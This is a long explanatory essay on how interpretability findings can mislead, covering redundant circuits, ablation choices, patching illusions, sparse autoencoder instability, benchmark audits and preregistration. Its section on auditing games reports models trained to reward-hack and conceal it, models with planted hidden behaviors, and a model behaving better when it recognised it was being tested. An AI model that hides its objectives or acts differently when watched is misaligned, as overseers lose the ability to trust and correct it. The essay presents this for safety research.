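The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both are all perfectly faithful. Researchers often prefer the smallest faithful circuit, but here that rule excludes the correct circuit, which has both units, and leaves a tie between A and B. No rule that treats the units alike can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Setting one unit at a time identifies the correct circuit, because only the circuit with both units then matches the full network.

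Switching units off one at a time would be misleading here. The output stays the same when only A or only B is off, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Similarly, when researchers ablate one component of a language model, other components can compensate, which is called the hydra effect.

Adding new kinds of intervention can shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly, but never lengthen it. In this example we know which interventions to add, but in a large network the spare paths may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. The paper recommends that researchers who can't narrow the list report every explanation on it. Here, they would report that either path is sufficient and that the evidence doesn't favor one.

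### What should replace a missing component?

The tie between A and B also depends on the choice of zero as the replacement value. Zero has no special meaning here. If the network's designer had numbered the two states the other way round, the same ablation would have set the units to what we now call 1. Many researchers use neither and copy in an activation from a random input instead. If X is 0 half the time, the circuits' faithfulness under each method is:

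| Circuit | Other units set to 0 | Other units copied from a random input | Other units set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A only, or B only | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The circuit with only A goes from perfect to no better than a constant answer, although the network has not changed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) reports similar sensitivity in real models, where seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate components can greatly change a circuit's score. The ablation method is therefore another of the forking paths in an interpretability study, and a faithfulness score means little unless the method is reported with it.

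*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) replaced the bare score with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior disappears without the circuit, and whether the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Of six circuits from earlier research, those built into a network by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits are an important control because, without them, the results for the other circuits might only have meant that the tests were too strict.

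A circuit can also fail a test because the network has a spare path. In the example with A and B, no circuit has all three properties when removed units are set to zero. The circuit with only A preserves the behavior, but the network still produces the behavior when A is removed. The circuit with both units includes one it doesn't need. So a failed test may mean that the researcher found the wrong circuit, or that the network has no circuit with all three properties.

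Finding a circuit in a large model raises a further problem, because patching every connection separately takes too long. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (change in activation) × (gradient of the output)

This estimate can miss spare paths completely. "A or B" can be written as A + B − AB, which has a gradient of 1 − B with respect to A and 1 − A with respect to B. When both units are 1, both gradients are zero, so both paths get a score of zero even though the output depends entirely on them. A popular method called EAP-IG reduces the problem by averaging the gradient while the input moves gradually from one prompt to the other. As A and B both move from 1 to 0, the average of 1 − B is one half, so each path gets half the credit.

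*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested how stable the method's circuits are. They varied considerably when the researchers resampled the inputs, paraphrased the prompts or changed the method's settings. Some of this variation may be sampling error, which more prompts would reduce. But if a network contains several equally good circuits, small changes in the data can determine which one the method finds, and more prompts may not help. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by testing each circuit on fresh prompts. If they all remain faithful, the network probably has redundant circuits.

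### Counting every explanation of a small network

To test how common rival explanations are, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates whose values always matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

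Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the researchers could not tell from a perfect score which one the network used.

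The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement between explanations, since two count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from a little noise), so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model's behavior covers far more inputs, which should eliminate many candidates. The experiments give some support for this, since the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates.

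The problem persisted in a richer task. The researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then examined only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to demonstrate it. Exhaustive counting can't settle this, because a language model has far too many circuits to enumerate.

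Several correct-looking explanations may be acceptable if the researcher only wants to predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, which is reasonable as long as the explanation has passed tests of the predictions it will be used for. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a network might find a perfectly faithful circuit for it. If the circuit is like the one with only A, deleting it will leave the ability intact, so the developer needs to know whether there is a B.

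### A swap that works through an unused path

Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden units to demonstrate this. For an input x, the units are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value of h₁ has no effect, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

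Now take the inputs 1 and 5, with hidden activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ from the second into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But suppose the researcher patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patching formula gives

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly, although it never touched the unit that carries the signal. The difference between the inputs came from h₁, where it has no effect, and the patch moved half of it into h₂, where it does. No ordinary input ever makes h₂ anything but zero.

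This can happen in real language models too. In GPT-2 Small, each multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately, has 3,072 neurons but passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the network. At least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activation space therefore have no effect on its output, much like h₁.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the name-position signal in the MLP of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. DAS found a direction there too. The table compares it with the direction in the residual stream. The percentages measure how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and a value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

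| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that has no effect on where the three main name-copying heads look.)

Before any patch, the model's odds for the right name over the wrong one were about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction in the log-odds brings this down to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one layer. But most of this effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly raises the odds for the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects.

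The usual safeguards would not have caught this. The MLP direction worked on new names and sentence templates, so it was not a coincidence in the training prompts. A null model would have been more useful, because the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

They found the same thing for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In many layers of a larger GPT-2 model, patching along one direction could change the answer, while patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. This may explain why editing a fact can succeed in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

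### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the patch reveals a real fact about how the network responds, and that a good method should be able to find such facts. Activations normally vary in directions that later layers don't read, so even a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part.

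They try to show this with the three-unit network. The direction for h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which splits into

(0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part is disconnected, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

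However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the problem worse, but with the rescaled direction the output is exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because the network's output is a single number that only one direction can affect, and removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves just that one. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP can affect the rest of the network in up to 768 independent directions, and there the test gave clearly different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

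Wu and colleagues also object that the effect in GPT-2 is weak. Patching along the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In their own work on another model, they had seen interchange-intervention accuracies of around 85%. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this job, so one of them can matter without changing the answer alone. The objection also applies less to the experiments on facts, where the patches often did change the answer.

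Much of the disagreement is about what it means to say that a network represents something in a certain place. Both sides accept that changing the MLP direction changes the output. The patch is enough to support that claim alone, which may be all that someone who wants to control the model needs. But the whole-layer result is strong evidence against the claim that this MLP passes later layers information about which name came first when the model reads an ordinary sentence. Patching the whole layer gives it exactly the activation it has on the other sentence, and that did nothing to make the model choose the wrong name. Researchers who find a promising direction should always run this check, which takes only one more patch per example.

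### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for variables along straight directions, but a network might store them in a more complicated way. Researchers can allow for this with an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between two inputs, then use the inverse map to convert the result back into activations. DAS is the special case where the map is a rotation.

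Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is worthless if the map can be any reversible function. For any algorithm and any network, some map then gives perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, provided that:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
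3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own group.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the trick possible. If every input has its own activation, the map can work like a lookup table from each activation to the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After the researcher swaps some of these values, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The algorithm's computation then happens in the map, and the network only has to have a distinct activation for each input and produce the right output from the activation that is put back.

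The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly any token in practice.

The theorem does not cover random networks, because they don't solve the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the theorem as a proof about random networks, but the evidence about them comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm with one internal variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, they fitted this algorithm to randomly initialized Pythia models of every size they tried, with 100% accuracy. They could also fit it to trained models too small to learn the task.

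The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training and even before the first step. Someone who looked only at this accuracy would have concluded that the network implemented the algorithm before it had learned anything.

### Can restricting the map restore the test?

The obvious defense is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A linear map can fail to fit, so a good fit is informative. In the same model, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. In the three-layer network that Sutter and colleagues used for the task with two pairs, the hypothesized variables were much harder to find with linear maps in the third layer than in the first, whereas flexible maps found them in every layer.

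Sutter and colleagues think it is sensible to allow only linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. But they can't justify this restriction in general, and other researchers have found features that networks store nonlinearly. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. Using a linear map also doesn't prevent the problem in GPT-2's MLP, because DAS found that direction with a linear map.

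Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful classifier can learn the task itself. It helps to test both probes and alignment maps on examples that differ from the training data in a relevant way. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned how to handle particular names rather than a general rule about their order.

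This is a useful check, but which new examples will expose a shortcut depends on the shortcut. New names exposed the flexible map, while the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP passed a test with new names and templates. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to random networks, report both scores, and compare them using the Monte Carlo test for probes. A flexible map that scores 100% on both trained and random networks would get a p-value of 1.

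### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many algorithms fit a network, it may be easier to test whether two networks use the *same* one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to do this without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They compare each variant's activations with those of its original and the other network. If the variant is closer to the other network about as often as to its original, the score is near 1, and the networks probably share an algorithm. If it is always closer to its original, the score is 0.

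Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between networks from different sorting programs, and only 0.01 between networks from sorting and counting programs. The method could therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, and also detect that some were related.

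On the sentences about Mary and John, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in the Pythia models and another in GPT-2. But to use the method, Sun and Toneva had to know which components don't matter, and for this test they took that information from those studies. If the circuits were incomplete, some of the variants may have changed the algorithm. The two families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less alike even if the algorithm were the same. The sorting and counting networks are more convincing evidence, because Sun and Toneva had written the programs and knew the right answers.

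## Reruns, planted answers and practical tasks

Unlike Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks, an ordinary language model has no known correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can still test an explanation by repeating the analysis to see whether they get the same result, hiding something in a model to see whether the method finds it, or using the explanation in a practical task and measuring how much it helps.

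### Two dictionaries that differ only in the seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a sparse autoencoder starts training. If a network had a single correct list of features and autoencoders found it, the seed would hardly matter. Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, and studies of GPT-2 reported that more than 90% of latents recurred across seeds.

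Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then matched the latents of the two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the dictionary directions and once using the encoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

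Only 42% of the latents met this standard, and only 30% did in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the larger model Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The agreement that Paulo and Belrose found is real, since the best match for a direction between two random dictionaries of this size would have a cosine of only about 0.15. Unshared latents can also be meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label got a detection score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Its cosine with the latent matched to it in the second autoencoder was only 0.10, so a researcher who had trained only that autoencoder would have missed the country-name latent. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high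 score, though, and latents that recurred more often had better labels on average.

Later work suggests that the missing latents matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and most respond to rare surface patterns such as particular strings of characters.

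The overlap also depends on choices unrelated to the network. It fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, and TopK autoencoders agreed less than the older kind that penalizes the sum of the activations. A researcher could raise the overlap by training a smaller dictionary, which wouldn't make any latent more accurate. Using the same seed can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection. A study that matched latents between neighboring layers of that collection may have succeeded partly because the autoencoders shared a starting point.

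Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Finding no deception latent in a model's dictionary therefore does not show that the model is honest, because training the dictionary with another seed might have produced one.

### An audit of the standard benchmark

Most researchers compare autoencoders by their scores on SAEBench, a suite of automated evaluations. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of these evaluations with three tests.

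One test measured noise. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder with different seeds, so any variation came from the evaluation itself, for example from the examples it happened to sample. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. An estimate of s from five runs is rough, so Chanin multiplies by 2.78, the limit for a 95% test with so few runs, where the usual figure is 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is then

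2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

One evaluation trains probes on five latents at a time for 113 datasets. Its average score was 0.800 and s was 0.002, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008. If one autoencoder scores 0.800 and another 0.805, the 0.005 gap could easily be noise.

Another test tracked the scores during training, since scores on a good measure should improve as an autoencoder learns. The remaining test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, calculated how well each recovered the features, and checked whether the benchmark scores ranked the autoencoders in the same order.

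Two of the measures did so badly that Chanin recommends abandoning them. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is a man. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and measures how much more this degrades that probe than the probes for other professions.

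When the evaluations removed 500 latents, the TPP and SCR scores both fell as the autoencoders trained. With the usual ten latents removed, TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the recovery of the known features. SCR's correlation was 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64.

The 113-dataset probing test came out best, but neither it nor automated label scores can show whether latents' directions are right, because both depend only on when latents are active. Chanin took an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its dictionary, so that every latent was active on the same text as before but had some other latent's direction. The probing score stayed at 0.881 and the label score at 0.790.

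The threshold of 3.93s is also limited to comparing two particular autoencoders, while researchers usually want to know which design is better. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. On several measures, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, a different variant came first with each of the three training seeds. If a researcher had trained each variant only once, the winner on those measures would have depended on the seed.

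### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

A rerun can repeat the same mistake, so it helps to test a method where the answer is known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as the chip's "behavior" and the transistors as its neurons (Science News, *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*).

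When Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time, some proved necessary for one game but not for the others. These transistors only help carry out elementary operations, such as adding two digits, that the one game happens to use. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might wrongly report a region for Donkey Kong, even though the intervention was sound. Washburn, writing for Kording's institution, reports that the methods "do not meaningfully describe" how the chip works.

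Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the aim as exposing weaknesses in what researchers call understanding. It is less clear whether the result carries over to brains. Engineers explain a chip as modules built from smaller modules, and Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarized that way. It is also unknown whether a language model can be.

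A transformer with a known circuit is a closer match to the models researchers want to interpret. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is certain. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so other researchers train a network while forcing it to follow a circuit they have chosen. This gives messier weights, and the correct circuit is still known.

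Tests like these are more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. A method that fails on a tidy network will probably fail on an untidy one, but success on the tidy network is weaker evidence that the method will work on the untidy one. Failures can also mislead if the artificial problem is harder than the real one in some respect, which may be true of the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used.

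### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and challenge others to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated without knowing what was wrong. Three had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The first three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*, and the fourth did not.

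Sparse autoencoders helped to find the objective, but the successful teams also had the training data, so we can't tell from the result how much the autoencoders contributed. In an online discussion, Marks later named semantic search as a good baseline in the game. Semantic search finds training documents by their meaning and doesn't use the model's internals.

A human team can investigate a model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming problems. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every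 model 16 times with each tool.

Here are some of the overall success rates:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with many prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
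| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write the *user's* next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. None of these requires access to the model's activations.

Interpretability tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, where the average success rate was 46.9% with such a tool and 40.2% with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders provided little overall benefit for any type of model, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case where they seemed to help. The agent found a model's hidden skepticism about laws to regulate AI in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone.

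If the autoencoder made no difference, a single comparison chosen in advance would show a gap at least this large in its favor about 0.8% of the time. But this comparison was a highlight from 56 models and a dozen tools, so the numbers alone aren't very convincing. The agent's steps are better evidence, because the latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy. Three other tools did even better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

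Evidence from inside a model can also mislead an investigator. Steering toward honesty often made models confess to misbehavior that nobody had trained into them, and the agent then followed those false leads. In another case, the agent failed to use helpful evidence. When investigating the model that faked its programming solutions, it saw a latent for the format of competitive programming problems but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

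The scoring doesn't measure false discoveries, the error that matters most here. Every model had a planted behavior, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A game that measured false discoveries would include some models with nothing planted and count how often the investigator confidently reported a hidden behavior in them.

### Does a planted behavior resemble a learned one?

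The *AuditBench* results, including how useful a tool appears, depend heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behavior. They trained some models on 40,000 invented documents describing it, and others on conversations demonstrating it. To teach concealment, they trained some models to imitate replies that didn't reveal the behavior, and for others they also penalized confessions. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and imitation, but 22.2% of the time on models trained with demonstrations and penalties. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors. In the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

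Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than a naturally misaligned one. They planted each behavior with a short, narrow round of training, and earlier research found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that emerged over months of general training might be spread more widely. It is also unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviors transfers to natural ones, according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method to evaluate interpretability tools.

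*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behavior, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The paper does not yet compare this method with other auditing methods.

### The case for practical tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, which have a measurable result today and stand in for something that will matter later. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make you believe you had made progress toward the larger goal.

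The argument rests partly on the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and Nanda admits in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to having learned little in the first half of that year. Nobody knew how much a slightly lower reconstruction error mattered. The team learned more when it made predictions that could fail. For example, it expected a probe built on a few interpretable latents to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on prompts with harmful intent and found that the linear probes did better.

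Nanda's favorite success is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. Researchers calculated a direction from the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about real use. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The result is useful because it shows that the 0% was misleading. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents "awareness of being tested", because pushing a model in an arbitrary direction might also make it behave worse. Subtracting random directions of the same size would test that.

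### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on autoencoder latents with five standard methods on 113 classification tasks. They asked whether adding autoencoders would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another, which avoids circular analysis.

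Adding probes on latents to the options slightly lowered average performance on the test examples, even though these probes performed best in the first step for 14 of the 113 tasks. They also didn't help when training examples were scarce or unbalanced. Ordinary logistic regression tended to do better when training data was mislabeled or when test examples differed from the training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues nearly reported the opposite. When the autoencoder probes used every token in a passage and the standard probes used only the last one, the autoencoders' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could use every token too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they had built a strong baseline.

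Researchers disagree on what this means for latents. Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. A linear probe can use everything in the activations, so restricting it to a few latents helps only if classifiers built from a few sensible concepts generalize better, which is a separate hypothesis. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because several attempts at useful tasks had failed, not because of any single experiment. He also thought such a large gap on harmful intent suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

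Both points can be right. The results are good evidence against using today's autoencoders as classifiers, but only indirect evidence about whether their latents are real.

### Steering and AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluent English, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The total is the harmonic mean

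3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer that scores zero on anything gets zero overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than autoencoders, as did other simple methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the autoencoders had performed poorly because their latents were badly labeled. They relabeled latents with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each site, they excluded latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latents and tags. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, though prompting still did better. The improvement also appeared in a layer they had not used to tune their method.

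This comparison favors the autoencoders in two ways. *AxBench* used one steering strength for all latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best strength for each. They also took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, apparently because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved as well.

They are stronger evidence for the labels themselves. Steering scored almost the same as prompting on including the concept. Dropping the requirement that latents influence the output made little difference, so labels based only on when a latent was active usually predicted what it would do. These results cover only the best matches between latents and common topics, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

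### Useful with the wrong name, real without a use

In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent ranked an Italian place above a non-Italian one 98.9% of the time. Its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent could be used to find Italian places, but its label would badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

Success at a task doesn't show that a latent's label is right, because the task tests only the cases it contains. Another latent, labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The latent responds to the English words, which the original task could not have revealed. A third latent scored 0.82 at distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, but it mainly responded to periods.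 The ChatGPT passages in that dataset were more likely to end with one.

A network can also really use a feature that nobody needs. If a prompt or a linear probe does the job just as well, a correct account of the mechanism won't improve the score. A failed proxy task therefore can't show that a feature is an illusion. We also can't confirm that a feature's name is right from success on the task.

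Critics also worry about how proxy tasks affect research. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. For example, a researcher who tuned autoencoders to do well on SCR with 500 latents would probably have made them worse. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* rejects the approach altogether. A commenter on the DeepMind essay argues that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda leaves some room for curiosity, with the team exploring freely for about two weeks before looking for an objective task that could show whether it has found anything.

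Researchers agree more about what sparse autoencoders are for. Nanda considers them worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a known concept, but "pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* and argue that it reconciles the positive and negative results. But in *AuditBench*, the agent's job was to find an unknown behavior, and autoencoders helped little overall. A more capable investigator might get more out of them, since this one sometimes had the right clue and ignored it.

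## Predictions and analysis plans recorded in advance

Even if sparse autoencoders are best at suggesting explanations, researchers still have to test those explanations. They can guard against forking paths by choosing the layer, metric and threshold before looking at the results, and recording those choices.

### Preregistration, registered reports and blind analysis

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the results. Binney, Smith and colleagues explain in *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) that the record needs a date and that nobody should be able to change it without leaving a trace. They also say that researchers can depart from the plan, but should report where and why, so that readers know which decisions came before the data. This exposes flexible analysis and HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), in which researchers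 present a surprising result as if they had predicted it.

A registered report adds peer review before the study. If the reviewers approve the introduction and methods, the journal commits to publishing the paper even if the results are null, which protects against publication bias. Reviewers can also point out a missing control while there is still time to add it. An ordinary preregistration gets much less scrutiny. According to Binney and colleagues, few if any journals require editors and reviewers to check it.

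Blind analysis hides the result from researchers while they decide how to analyze the data. Particle physicists sometimes add a secret number to their measurements and remove it only after they have settled on an analysis. In interpretability, a colleague could shuffle the labels "honest" and "deceptive" among the prompts. The researcher could then fix bugs, discard malformed prompts and decide how to average over tokens. Any difference between the two groups at this stage is noise, so the researcher gains nothing by choosing an analysis that enlarges it. The colleague then supplies the real labels, and the researcher runs the analysis once. Blinding is useful when the data are too unfamiliar for the researcher to plan every step in advance.

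All of these methods reduce findings due to chance and selection, but they don't automatically catch a pattern that researchers have mislabeled or attributed to the wrong source. For example, a preregistered probe can pass its test using only information from word vectors, unless the plan includes a null model that would reveal this.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had declared the outcomes in a public registry before publication for all the later trials and none of the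 earlier ones.

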